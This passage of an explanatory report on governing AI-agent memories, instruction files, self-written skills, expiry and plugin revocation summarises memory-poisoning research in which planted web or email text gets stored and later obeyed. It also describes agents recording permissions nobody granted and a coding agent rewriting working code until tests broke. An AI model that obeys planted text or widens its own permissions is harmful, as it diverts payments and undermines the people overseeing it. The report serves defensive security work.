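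Returning to 2.3.1 would bring back the PDF flaw, so staff would have to enter PDF invoices by hand again. It also wouldn't restore the plugin's saved data, which Claude Code keeps in a separate folder that survives updates. If 2.3.2 had changed the format of that data, 2.3.1 might be unable to read it, so the firm copies the data folder on each machine before the update.

The reviewer then enters the new version, hash and review date in the inventory and scans all 18 machines. Seventeen have the new hash. The last is a laptop whose owner has been on holiday since before the release, so it will keep the flawed version until the owner next starts Claude Code. The reviewer leaves the record for that machine open and asks the owner not to process PDF invoices until the update has run.

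## Reviewing memories, standing instructions and self-written skills

Unlike the pinned version of `invoice-helper`, the memory that lets one clerk's agent pay Alder Print without asking was never approved. Skills that the agent writes for itself and standing instructions that a team adds a line at a time are often unapproved too. The best time to check any of these is when a person or the agent creates it.

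### One memory from conversation to storage

Suppose on 3 June the agent stopped to ask the clerk about an Alder Print invoice for £180. The clerk replied that it was fine and there was no need to ask, meaning only that invoice. The table shows what happens to the remark in a typical memory system.

| Step | What happened to the remark | Where a check could stand |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | It shared a session with the text of several invoices, which outsiders wrote | The software labels each passage with its source |
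| Extraction | The model judged it worth keeping and noted "No need to ask about Alder Print invoices" | A person compares the note with the original words |
| Consolidation | On 20 July the model merged the note with another one, that the clerk treats bills under £500 as routine | The software keeps both originals and gives the merged note no more authority than they had |
| Storage | The software saved "Skip confirmation for Alder Print invoices under £500" and updated the memory index | The software rejects any record about payments that nobody has confirmed |

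The clerk had excused only one invoice, but seven weeks later the agent had a lasting permission. This can happen without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites experiments in which agents' memory writers recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in ordinary runs. Ding and colleagues describe a related problem, in which merging memories deletes the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on recall tests.

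Extraction is the best step for a person to check, because the clerk still remembers what they meant. By 20 July the June transcript would be gone, so a reviewer would have only the agent's wording.

### Evidence that outsiders can plant memories

An outsider can also deliberately get text into an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways agents save something: an explicit request, a general policy of keeping useful information, a summary of a long conversation, and a skill written up after a task. It also sorts attacks on memory into six classes. In all six, the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

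The researchers tested 3,240 cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task that involved text with a planted instruction. The researchers then searched the agent's memory for the instruction. If they found it, they opened a new session and made a related request to see whether the agent followed the instruction.

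| What the planted text did | OpenClaw stored it | Hermes stored it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the agent outright to remember something | 18% | 43% |
| Made the request depend on a likely reply from the user | 68% | 76% |
| Repeated a claim so that a summary would keep it | 45% | 85% |
| Presented a false fact as background information | 8% | 65% |
| Imitated a record of an earlier success | 32% | 73% |
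| Shaped a task that the agent then wrote up as a skill | Not applicable | 58% |
| **Average** | **34%** | **67%** |

Once stored, the instruction affected the later session in 17 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes. The chance that an attack works from start to finish is about 5 percent on OpenClaw and 43 percent on Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results.

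Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. The comparison between the agents is probably more useful than the rates, because a different model could give different rates. In some cases the researchers also pasted the text into the request instead of letting the agent fetch it.

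Filtering what the agent reads catches only some attacks. The best of four filters caught 84 percent of attacks with suspicious wording but only 43 percent of those that read like ordinary information. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an attacker spreads an instruction over several plausible records. The harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together, so a reviewer who reads one record at a time could approve them all.

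### Checks before a memory is written

Dash and colleagues recommend checking what the agent is about to save, and limiting what it may save in the first place. A policy such as "save important information" leaves that decision to the model. A stricter policy could set a rule for each source:

- **The owner's messages** can create facts and preferences, and can create permissions once the owner has confirmed them.
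- **Web pages, emails and documents** can create facts labelled with their source, but never instructions.
- **The agent's own conclusions** get no more authority than the least trusted text behind them, a rule that *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out.

The software has to record the source of each passage, because a model can't reliably identify the source once everything is in the same context.

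The software should also store facts separately from instructions. "Alder Print bills us on the first of the month" is a fact, while "Don't ask about Alder Print" is an instruction, and a note that contains both needs splitting. A note without instructions can still cause harm, since a false bank account number can redirect a payment. The agent should therefore use a trusted source to check any fact that determines where money or data goes.

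A person should confirm any record that would let the agent publish, pay, delete, share or skip a question it would otherwise ask. The confirmation prompt should show the record's exact text, what it covers and how long it lasts. The clerk would probably have said no if the agent had asked, "Pay all Alder Print invoices under £500 without asking, from now on?"

The software must store that confirmation outside the note, because anyone can write "user-confirmed" in a piece of text. It should also tie the confirmation to one person, one payee and one kind of action.

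People would get used to clicking through prompts if they saw too many. The made-up firm has 2,400 high-tier memories among 200 staff, or 12 each. If those built up over a year, each person would see about one prompt a month, which seems few enough to read properly.

### Signed and origin-bound memory

Checks made when the agent saves a memory don't catch records added by another route. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) addresses this by signing memories. When the agent saves a record through the approved route, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time. Before the agent uses the record, the software checks the code and discards the record if the code doesn't match. Someone who breaks into the database but doesn't have the key can't create a valid record.

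Sharma tested this with 15 questions about an invented company's policies. Unsigned false records led to the attacker's answer 93 to 100 percent of the time without the check and never with it.

Signing doesn't help when a false record comes through the approved route. A user of a shared agent can state something untrue in a chat, and the agent will save and sign it. With signing alone, attacks of this kind still succeeded at least 93 percent of the time.

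Sharma therefore adds a vote. The software retrieves 20 memories, and the agent answers the question five times, each time using five of them chosen at random. Another model judges the answers, and the software returns one that matches the majority verdict. A single false record has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of being in any one sample, and it needs to be in at least three of the five to win. The chance of that is at most

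10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104.

In the tests, the false record won 8.0 percent of the time. The vote needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it weakens quickly as false records accumulate. With three false records among the 20, the limit rises from 10 to 68 percent.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) bases a record's permitted uses on its source and fixes them when the software saves the record. A record from the owner or an approved tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, and outside text can't authorise anything. Text from a web page still counts as outside text after the agent summarises or rewords it.

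Before a payment, the software checks whether a detail such as the payee came from an outside record. If it did, the payment needs either support from two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and its bank, or a new approval from the owner. That approval covers only that payee and amount and can be used only once.

In tests on eight models, mostly from 2025, an unprotected agent took the attacker's action 68 percent of the time when outside records were reworded or otherwise disguised. With Louck's method, none of 768 attempts succeeded, and every legitimate action with enough support went ahead. A method that follows links between records, like the one in *MemLineage* (2026), let through 47 percent of attacks, partly because the link can disappear when the agent paraphrases.

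Louck designed the winning method and the test, and wrote the versions of the rival methods used in it, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. The protection depends on correct source labels, and it doesn't stop a false record from influencing an ordinary answer.

Neither method can detect when a genuine record has gone out of date. Suppose the clerk had confirmed the £500 rule in June, and in October another company bought Alder Print and began sending inflated bills. Both methods would still accept the record in December, because the signature would be valid and the record would have come from the clerk. They check how the record was written, not whether the rule still makes sense after later events.

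Louck found that a planted record has no more authority after eight sessions than on the first day, so waiting doesn't help an attacker. For the same reason, a permission doesn't lose authority as it ages. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists a record's source and its validity period as separate things to track. In Sharma's method, changing the secret key acts as a crude time limit, but it invalidates every older memory, including the good ones. A permission needs its own end date, and the software has to check that date each time the agent reads the record.

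### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users see

Chat assistant users can't add these checks themselves, but they can look at some of what the assistant has saved. The table shows the main controls at the end of 2025. The companies change them often, so the current settings page is the better guide.

| Assistant | What the user could see | What the user could change | What was harder to inspect |
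|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of saved memories, and the user's own custom instructions | Delete single memories, edit the instructions, or turn memory off | Details it drew from past chats, which had no complete list |
| Claude | A written summary of what it remembered, with a separate one for each project | Edit the summary, or pause or reset memory | Past chats that it could search when they seemed relevant |
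| Gemini | A list of information and instructions the user had saved | Add, edit or delete entries, or turn off the use of past chats | What it inferred from past chats, which had no complete list |

A list is easier to review because the user can judge and delete one entry at a time. A summary shows more clearly how the assistant has combined what it remembers, which may make a wrong conclusion easier to spot. In either format, the user should look first for anything that reads like a permission. A wrong preference does little harm when the assistant can only chat, but it can do more once the user connects an email account.

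### How standing-instruction files age

Researchers have been able to study thousands of standing instructions because these instructions are easier to find than memories and most coding projects keep their history in Git.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 instruction files and found that developers revised most of them, usually by adding a little. A typical edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while typical deletions were under 15 words for every kind of file. Of 100 edits the researchers read, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

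Long files leave more room for contradictions. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) checked 100 files from popular projects. They found 42 with more than 200 lines, the length Anthropic recommends staying under, and 16 with contradictory instructions. One of these 16 gave two different folders for new components. They also found 24 files that had never changed since their creation, though the code in all of those projects had.

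Estimates of how many files are out of date depend on what researchers count. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found at least one apparently outdated reference to code in 23 percent of 356 projects. Such references made up only 1.3 percent of those they could verify, and when one of the researchers inspected 50 apparently outdated references, 32 were real errors.

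*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) estimates that 2.2 percent of the file and folder locations in such files are wrong, slightly fewer than in README files written for people. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Many of these rules probably describe a design the team wants but hasn't built yet.

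An outdated instruction matters because agents follow it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to match the file, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

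Xu and Wu think this happens because the software presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code only as tool output. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation contradicts it and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4 to 91 percent.

That sentence is useful when the file is out of date, which was true of every project in the experiment. It could do harm when the code needs to change. If a team writes the rule "Do not use this library; we are replacing it", the old code will still use the library, and the sentence could lead the agent to ignore the rule and use it too. Ghimire and Damian's result suggests that such rules are common. A safer version would apply only to lines that describe the code, and would leave deliberate rules in force.

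It isn't clear that these files improve an agent's work overall. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 coding tasks. The files didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, and they raised costs by more than 20 percent. Developer-written files did better than model-generated ones. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, though the test could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

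*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that the median task took 29 percent less time with an AGENTS.md file. The studies used different tasks and agents, so the effect on cost is still unsettled.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed specific instructions well but gained nothing from general descriptions of the project. That is a good reason to keep a short file of things the agent couldn't learn from the code and delete the rest.

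### A review routine for standing instructions

Each rule should have an owner, a reason and the date somebody last checked it. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular projects in which 74 percent of instructions to agents gave no reason. Without a reason, a reviewer can't tell whether a rule is obsolete or prevents a problem nobody remembers. The reason can go next to the rule, where it may also help the model handle unusual cases. The owner and date can go in the inventory, so they don't add to what the model reads in every session. Git can show who last edited a line, but that person may have only fixed the spelling without checking the rule.

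In the made-up firm, a review of three lines from the finance team's instruction file might look like this:

| Rule | Owner | Reason | Decision on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to confirm every payment | Accounts manager | Outsiders write the invoices | Keep it; the Alder Print memory conflicts with it and must go |
| Enter tax in column F | The clerk | The layout of the accounting form | Change to column G, because the form changed in October |
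| Write dates as day, month, year | Nobody | Unknown | Delete it, because the accounting system already rejects other formats |

Every time the code changes, a script can run the check that Treude and Baltes used, which flags references to things that no longer exist. A person has to decide whether a rule is still wanted.

When two rules conflict, the reviewer should ask both owners which one applies, rewrite it with any exceptions and remove the other. Keeping both and adding "the newer rule wins" would make the model work out which is newer. The reviewer also has to search memories, skills and scheduled tasks for conflicts, because in the finance team's case the conflicting text wasn't in the instruction file.

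If a team wants a rule that its code doesn't yet follow, the rule should state that it applies to new code only. This tells the agent not to copy the old pattern and not to rewrite working code as Codex did.

### Probation for skills the agent wrote

A skill that an agent writes for itself is more powerful than most memories because it tells the agent how to act. Dash and colleagues found that Hermes saved such skills without any check on their contents. If a skill contains a harmful step, an agent that also revises its own skills can make it worse, because it treats each run without an error as a sign that every step is right and builds later versions around the harmful one.

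Probation keeps a new skill out of normal use until somebody has reviewed and tested it:

1. The software saves the skill in a folder from which the agent doesn't load skills automatically. The owner can still ask for it by name.
2. The record includes the task it came from and any outside text the agent read during that task.
3. A reviewer reads it and asks why each step is there. One success shows that the steps worked together, but some may have been unnecessary or specific to that day.
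4. The owner tests it on invented data, then on real work. The skill gets no new permissions, and a person confirms anything that would be hard to undo.
5. If it passes, the firm records its hash and owner and moves it into normal use. If the agent rewrites it, the new version goes back to the first step.

The month-end skill in the clerk's inventory would probably have failed at step 3. A reviewer would have asked why it skipped confirmation for one supplier and traced the reason to the Alder Print memory. Testing alone might have missed this, because the skill would have paid the right amounts. A skill's expiry rules should set how many successful runs it needs and how long its probation can last.

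Probation takes time and removes some of the convenience of an agent that learns by itself. If each of the firm's 200 agents wrote one skill a month, reviewing them at 15 to 30 minutes each would take 50 to 100 hours a month. The firm could reserve the full process for high-tier skills and any that staff want to share. A skill that only arranges one person's notes can go into use after that person has read it.

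### Review by a model or by a person

A model can read far more than a person can, but its accuracy depends on what it is looking for. In the study by dos Santos and colleagues, a small Gemini model was right about 58 of the 62 files it flagged for repeating rules that other software already enforced, but only 16 of the 28 it flagged for contradictions.

Models do worse when someone has disguised the problem. Louck had models score memories for signs of malice and tried different thresholds for blocking them. The strictest threshold stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate action. A threshold that allowed all the legitimate actions missed 26 percent of the attacks. In a separate test, one model flagged nothing.

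People aren't consistent either. In a study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, two researchers disagreed about how to classify 34 of 100 edits to instruction files. A person reading hundreds of memories in a row would also get tired and start to skim.

The best filter Dash and colleagues tested caught 68 percent of attacks overall, with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless text. If 100 of the firm's 120,000 memories were malicious, and the filter worked as well on stored memories as it did on incoming text, it would flag about 1,270 memories, including 68 of the malicious ones, and miss the other 32. At three minutes each, a person could read the flagged memories in about 63 hours, compared with 6,000 hours for the whole collection.

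The firm can therefore use a model to choose what people read, but it shouldn't treat an unflagged memory as approved. Permissions should go to a person whether or not the model flags them, because only the owner can say whether they want the agent to have that power. The model can also group records by supplier, account or task before the person reads them, which makes it easier to notice several harmless-looking notes that together change where a payment goes.

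## Setting expiry dates

Revoking a bad memory requires someone to find it first, but an expiry date takes effect even if nobody does. In the opening example, a 90-day term would have ended the February upload task in May, eight months before the developer switched it back on.

*Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes two cases that expiry could have prevented. A customer-support agent treated a billing dispute as active four months after it had ended. Another kept repeating deployment advice from instructions that a newer version had replaced.

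The length of the term limits how long unnoticed harm can last. An item that goes wrong at a random moment in a 90-day term stays in use for another 45 days on average, which is too long for anything already known to be dangerous. Expiry also achieves nothing if the owner renews every item without reading it.

### Fixed lifetimes and renewal on use

An item with a fixed lifetime expires a set time after its creation, however useful it has been. For example, AWS's sample software deletes an agent's memories after 90 days by default. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but it discards good memories along with bad ones.

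SurrealDB, a database company, limits the damage by setting a seven-day limit only on facts about the current context, not on facts about a person's identity. Its software also keeps expired facts in the history but stops returning them as current. An hourly job makes this change, so a fact can remain current for up to an hour after it expires. AWS's deletion job runs once a night. An agent that checks the expiry date whenever it reads a record would avoid both delays.

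Renewal on use keeps an item for as long as the agent goes on using it. AWS's software has a graded version of this rule, which gives each memory a score:

score = 0.4e^(−0.0268a) + 0.35e^(−0.0268u) + 0.25 × min(n/50, 1)

Here *a* is the age of the memory in days, *u* is the number of days since the agent last read it, and *n* is how many times the agent has read it. Memories that score below 0.3 become candidates for merging or deletion.

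This rule can protect a harmful memory from deletion, because the memory becomes safer each time the agent uses it. Suppose Alder Print sends an invoice every week, and each time the clerk's agent reads the "skip confirmation" memory and pays without confirming. The second and third terms alone add up to at least 0.39 after 20 invoices and at least 0.54 after 50.

AWS's 90-day limit would still remove that memory, because it applies before the scoring. However, AWS suggests that companies consider exempting procedural memories, which record learned ways of doing things, and a model could easily classify "skip confirmation for Alder Print" as one. Frequent use is also poor evidence of value. Li's survey of skill collections cites a benchmark in which high rates of skill use didn't necessarily mean the skills helped.

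An edit can also renew an item. When Google Cloud's Memory Bank generates an update to an existing memory, it resets the expiry date to a full term from that moment. Under this rule, the merge on 20 July would have given the Alder Print permission a new term, although no person had looked at it.

### Renewal after a check against the source

A safer rule is to renew an item only if it still agrees with its source. GitHub Copilot does this for facts about a code repository. In an example from GitHub (2026), a memory that the version number must match in three files is stored with a reference to the relevant line in each. The agent opens those lines before using the memory. In its prompt, GitHub encourages the agent to save the memory again with a new timestamp if the lines support it, or to save a correction if they contradict it or no longer exist.

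GitHub tested this by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that agents found and corrected them in every test case. This is encouraging for obvious errors, but a false conclusion that cites real, relevant code would be harder to catch. The check also depends on the model following its prompt.

Skills can go out of date when the services and packages they use change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a tool that turns a skill's assumptions about the outside world into tests that software can run. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill still worked, while simpler checks had a false-positive rate of 40 percent. With the strongest model, every alarm about a known change was correct, but SkillGuard found only 76 percent of the outdated skills. A firm that renewed every skill with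 no alarm would therefore renew about a quarter of the outdated ones, so even a skill that keeps passing needs a date by which a person must review it.

Checking a permission means going back to the person entitled to grant it and asking again, because there is no code or web page to check it against. Even if the transcript of the clerk's June conversation had survived, it would show only what the clerk wanted in June.

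### Retirement for poor results

An agent can also retire a skill that often fails. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, score each skill with a smoothed success rate:

(passes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Adding 1 to the successes and 2 to the trials counts one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a single early result can't push the score to 0 or 1. A new skill starts at (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 0.5. A skill that has passed 7 of 8 trials scores (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8.

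In this system, a skill starts on probation, becomes active when its score rises above 0.6, and moves to an archive if the score falls below 0.2. A single success raises a new skill's score to 2/3, which activates it. Four failures in a row from the start lower the score to 1/6, which archives the skill. Long inactivity or an explicit rejection by the user can also send a skill to the archive.

One successful run is too little evidence for a skill that the agent wrote itself. The firm could require eight runs without a failure, which gives a score of 9/10. This is still a modest test, since a skill that works only 70 percent of the time would pass it about one time in 17.

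A long record of success makes the formula slow to react to new failures. Suppose a skill has passed all 20 of its runs when the accounting system changes, and every later run fails. By the formula alone, the score would take 84 failures to drop below 0.2. Counting only the last ten runs would reduce that to nine. Tang and colleagues' full system matched or beat seven alternatives on five kinds of task. They also tested it with five parts removed one at a time, but archiving was not among them, so their thresholds are only a starting point.

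Other systems avoid discarding skills after a few chance failures. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) requires a minimum number of uses before a high error rate can remove a skill. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for how much a skill helps, and permanently removes it as harmful only when the whole range is below zero. These safeguards suit low-risk skills such as formatting slides, but one unexplained failure is reason enough to suspend a skill that makes payments.

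Comparing results with and without a skill can also mislead. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that scores may be equal because the model succeeds without the skill or because it fails even with it. Only the first case shows that the model no longer needs the skill. The result applies only to the model tested, so a company that changes models has to run the comparison again.

A retired skill may come back if the agent relearns it. *Selm* (2026) moves poor skills to a "graveyard" and stops them from returning under the same identity. The graveyard is a form of tombstone, though an agent could still write a similar skill under another name.

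Success rates are a measure of usefulness and can miss harm entirely. The clerk's month-end skill, for example, would have scored well.

### Time limits in three products

**Microsoft Foundry Agent Service**, a platform for building agents, added time limits for memories in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)*, a developer sets a default lifetime when creating a memory store. The sample code uses 30 days, and 0 means memories never expire. The default applies to all kinds of memory, so a permission to pay bills gets the same lifetime as a preference for dark roast coffee. Developers can simply keep permissions in a separate store with a shorter default.

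The limit doesn't apply to stores that existed before Microsoft introduced the feature, so a company's oldest memories may be exempt. Microsoft also advises developers to check whether their version allows changes to the limit after they create a store. When the service updates and consolidates a memory, it resets the last-updated time, which probably restarts the countdown to expiry. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) presents the limits as a way to retire "older, lower-value memories", but they select memories by age alone.

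**Amazon Bedrock AgentCore** requires an expiry of between 1 and 365 days for raw events, such as messages, according to AWS's developer reference page *Memory*. The long-term records extracted from these events have no built-in expiry. AWS's *Use short-term memory* warns that deleting an event doesn't remove the information derived from it.

AWS's sample software fills this gap, but a company has to install and run it. It deletes records older than 90 days, scores the rest, and has a model merge the low-scoring ones in batches of ten. AgentCore doesn't list when an agent last read a record, so the software works this out from access logs. AWS recommends keeping conversation summaries for 30 to 60 days and facts and preferences for 6 to 12 months.

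The merging step could undo the expiry. The software saves the merged text as a new record and deletes the originals. If the new record gets a new creation date, as seems likely, an old permission inside it lasts another 90 days, and each later merge could extend it again. A merged record should keep the earliest expiry date among the originals.

**GitHub Copilot** deletes memories that go unused for 28 days. GitHub's January 2026 announcement said memories expired automatically after that period and didn't mention renewal. By June, GitHub's documentation had added that the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses a memory.

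Copilot validates facts about a repository against the current code, but relies on its "best judgment" to decide whether a user's preference still applies. Each use renews a preference, so an unwise one such as "don't ask before deleting old branches" could last indefinitely. Users can view and delete their own preferences, and should do so from time to time.

Some other products keep everything unless the owner intervenes. According to OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention*, memories in its search software accumulate indefinitely by default, but an experimental feature can delete them based on their age or number.

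### Whether pruning improves performance

A smaller memory can make an agent more accurate if the software removes the right things. In *Let Them Sleep* (2026), an agent periodically ran a "sleep cycle" that pruned its memory. In all three of the study's settings, a smaller, curated memory gave better results than a larger, uncurated one.

In one conversation in the same study, the agent ran 21 sleep cycles, removed 43 percent of its memories and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. The method treated any memory involved in a failure as its cause, but this conversation had a natural error rate of 35 percent, so it probably discarded good memories because the questions were hard. Archiving memories in advance also hurt performance on questions about the past, such as where somebody used to live, which is a good reason to keep expired facts in a history that the agent can search for such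 questions.

Repairing skills seems to matter more than removing them. In *SkillOps* (2026), switching off regular maintenance of a skill collection lowered the success rate from 79.5 to 71.9 percent. Among individual maintenance actions, repairing skills and adding checks produced most of the benefit, while retiring skills had a smaller effect. Replacing an outdated file path, for example, keeps the rest of a skill that deletion would throw away.

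In a GitHub test, developers merged 90 percent of the code changes Copilot proposed when it had memory and 83 percent when it didn't. This shows that a memory system with checking and expiry can be useful, but the test didn't separate the effect of expiry from that of memory itself.

A company can measure how deletion affects its own agent by asking it the same questions before and after each round and comparing the scores, as AWS recommends. In AWS's sample report, one question's score rises from 0.82 to 0.85 and another's falls from 0.74 to 0.71, but both stay above their minimums. The questions should include some about rare but important cases, because most rules delete rarely used memories first.

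All of these experiments measured how well agents did their tasks. They support removing outdated facts and repairing or removing poor skills. Companies expire permissions for a different reason, which is to limit the damage from a permission nobody remembers, and they accept that an agent may be slower if it has to ask again.

### Revocation lists and short leases

Web certificates are a useful precedent for extensions. A certificate is an issuer's statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. If someone steals the key, the issuer can add the certificate to a revocation list, but this protects only browsers that check the list. For years, many browsers accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the issuer's server, because rejecting it would have blocked working websites whenever that server failed. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore get a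 revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check.

Certificate issuers and browser makers responded partly by shortening certificates' lifetimes. In 2025 their joint standards body, the CA/Browser Forum, voted to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days, which is short enough that the forum's rules don't require issuers to provide a way to revoke them. Frequent renewal is practical because software does it automatically.

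A lease lets an agent use an extension for a limited time. The agent's software regularly requests renewal from the company's server and disables the extension if the lease runs out. The software has to enforce this itself, since a model might not follow an instruction to stop.

Suppose an extension installed on a company's 1,000 machines turns out to be malicious. The company adds it to a revocation list, and 950 machines disable it the next time they check. The other 50 can't reach the company's server for 10 days. With only the list, they could run the extension for all 10 days, a total of 500 machine-days. If the extension also had a 3-day lease, they could run it for at most 3 days each, a total of 150 machine-days.

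The lease also stops sound extensions. If each of the 50 machines has nine sound extensions on the same terms, and all the leases began just before contact was lost, those extensions will be unavailable for seven days. Avoiding 350 machine-days of exposure therefore means losing 50 × 9 × 7 = 3,150 extension-days of use. Staff face this loss whenever they are out of contact, even when no extension is malicious.

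A lease is less useful on a machine with no internet connection, because an agent that relies on a cloud model can't work there and malicious code can't send data out until the connection returns. A laptop that can reach the internet but not the company's server is more dangerous.

The company should therefore use both a list for quick action on connected machines and short leases for high-tier extensions on machines the list can't reach. Lower-tier extensions could keep running with a warning. If machines renew their 3-day leases every day, each has at least two days left when it loses contact, so the server can be down for almost two days without stopping anyone's work.

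### The workload

The made-up firm's agents have 600 memories each. If every memory had a 90-day term and the expiry dates were spread evenly, about 6.7 memories per agent (600 / 90) would come up for renewal each day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take every employee 20 minutes a day, or about 67 hours across the 200 staff, and most people would soon click "renew" without reading.

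If only the 30 most powerful memories needed a person's decision, there would be 30 / 90 ≈ 0.33 decisions a day, or one every three days, which would take an average of one minute a day. The 30 would be the agent's 12 high-tier memories and the 18 medium-tier ones that could do the most damage.

Software can handle the other 570 by checking facts against their sources and letting the rest lapse when the agent stops using them. Renewing an entry each time the agent uses it is acceptable for low-tier memories, such as a preference about date formats.

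Some items, such as restrictions, shouldn't expire automatically. If the finance team's rule that a person must confirm every payment lapsed, the agent would gain freedom that nobody had approved. Such a rule needs a review date, but it should stay in force until its owner removes it. Inactivity limits also need care, because a 90-day limit would delete a skill for preparing the annual accounts long before its next use.

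The software should warn the owner a week before an item expires and keep a disabled copy for a month in case the owner still needs it. Privacy law may require deleting personal data sooner.

### Suggested terms

The terms below are this report's judgement, since none of the experiments above compared terms of different lengths. A firm should therefore adjust them after seeing how many renewals its staff can read properly.

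| Item | Suggested term | What renews it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, standing instruction or saved permission that lets the agent publish, pay, delete, share or skip a question | 90 days, or 30 days for payments | The owner, after reading the exact text | It lapses |
| Instruction that restricts the agent | Review every six months | The owner | It stays in force, and the software reminds the owner again |
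| Fact with a source that software can check | 90 days | A successful check, for up to a year before a person must look | It lapses but stays in the history |
| Preference about style or convenience | 90 days since last use | Use | It lapses |
| High-tier extension | Six months, with a 3-day lease | A full review for the term; daily contact with the company's server for the lease | The software disables it |
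| Other extension | One year | A review | The software disables it |
| Skill the agent wrote, on probation | 30 days | Eight clean runs, which can include tests on invented data, and a person's approval | The software archives it |
| Scheduled task | 90 days, including any time when it is paused | The owner, after rereading the prompt | It stops running |
| Connector's credentials | 90 days, or less if the service allows | The owner, by signing in again | The connector loses access |

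## Revoking an extension

Once an extension is known to be malicious, waiting for even a three-day lease to expire is too slow. The owner has to remove it from the machines that run it and revoke its access to the accounts it could use, all on the same day.

Suppose that in January a security company reports that the PDF package inside `invoice-helper` 2.3.2 is malicious. The package behaved normally for a month, so the made-up firm's review and two-day trial missed the problem. It is now sending the finance staff's login tokens for the accounting system to an attacker, and it is installed on 18 machines.

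### The order of the steps

| Step | What the firm does | Reason for doing it then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new installations | Takes the plugin out of both its catalogues and blocks it in the company's settings | A cleaned machine could otherwise install it again |
| 2. Disable running copies | Has the finance staff close Claude Code | An open session keeps the hooks and connectors it has already loaded |
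| 3. End processes and scheduled tasks | Ends any program the plugin started and pauses the tasks that use it | A separate program can outlive the agent, and a task can start a new session overnight |
| 4. Cancel credentials | Cancels the tokens in the accounting system itself | The stranger's copies work until the accounting system rejects them |
| 5. Delete copies | Saves one copy and the logs, then deletes the rest | A running program can lock or rewrite its files, and investigators need the evidence |
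| 6. Leave a tombstone | Records the name, the hashes of the bad versions and the reason | Something that still depends on the plugin may try to fetch it |
| 7. Verify | Scans all 18 machines and checks that the old tokens fail | Any earlier step may have failed without an error message |
| 8. Tell users | Explains what happened and what they need to do | By now the firm knows the answers |

The first three steps take minutes and are easy to undo, so the firm can begin them when it receives a credible report, before anyone has confirmed it. At the same time, it should send staff a short warning to close Claude Code and make no payments through it.

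Step 4 should start at once if tokens are leaking, as they are here. One person can cancel the tokens while another works on the machines. Signing in again has to wait until the plugin has stopped running, because it would steal the new tokens too.

Sometimes nobody can be sure that step 3 is complete. The axios attackers' script installed a remote-control program that kept running after the developer deleted the package. If an extension has run unknown code, reinstalling the machine's operating system is safer than searching for whatever it left behind.

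Deleting an extension too early can destroy evidence, as it did for Cyberhaven users who uninstalled the extension before checking its local storage. This can also happen in Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic, uninstalling a plugin from the last place it is installed also deletes its data folder by default. The firm should use the `--keep-data` option or copy the folder before uninstalling.

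### Blocking and removing a plugin in Claude Code

Administrators can use two settings to limit where plugins come from. `strictKnownMarketplaces` is an allowlist of registries, and an empty list blocks all of them, including Anthropic's own. `blockedMarketplaces` lists registries to block. Anthropic says Claude Code checks both lists before downloading anything, both when someone adds a registry and when it installs, refreshes or updates a plugin. A registry added before it was blocked therefore can't supply anything further.

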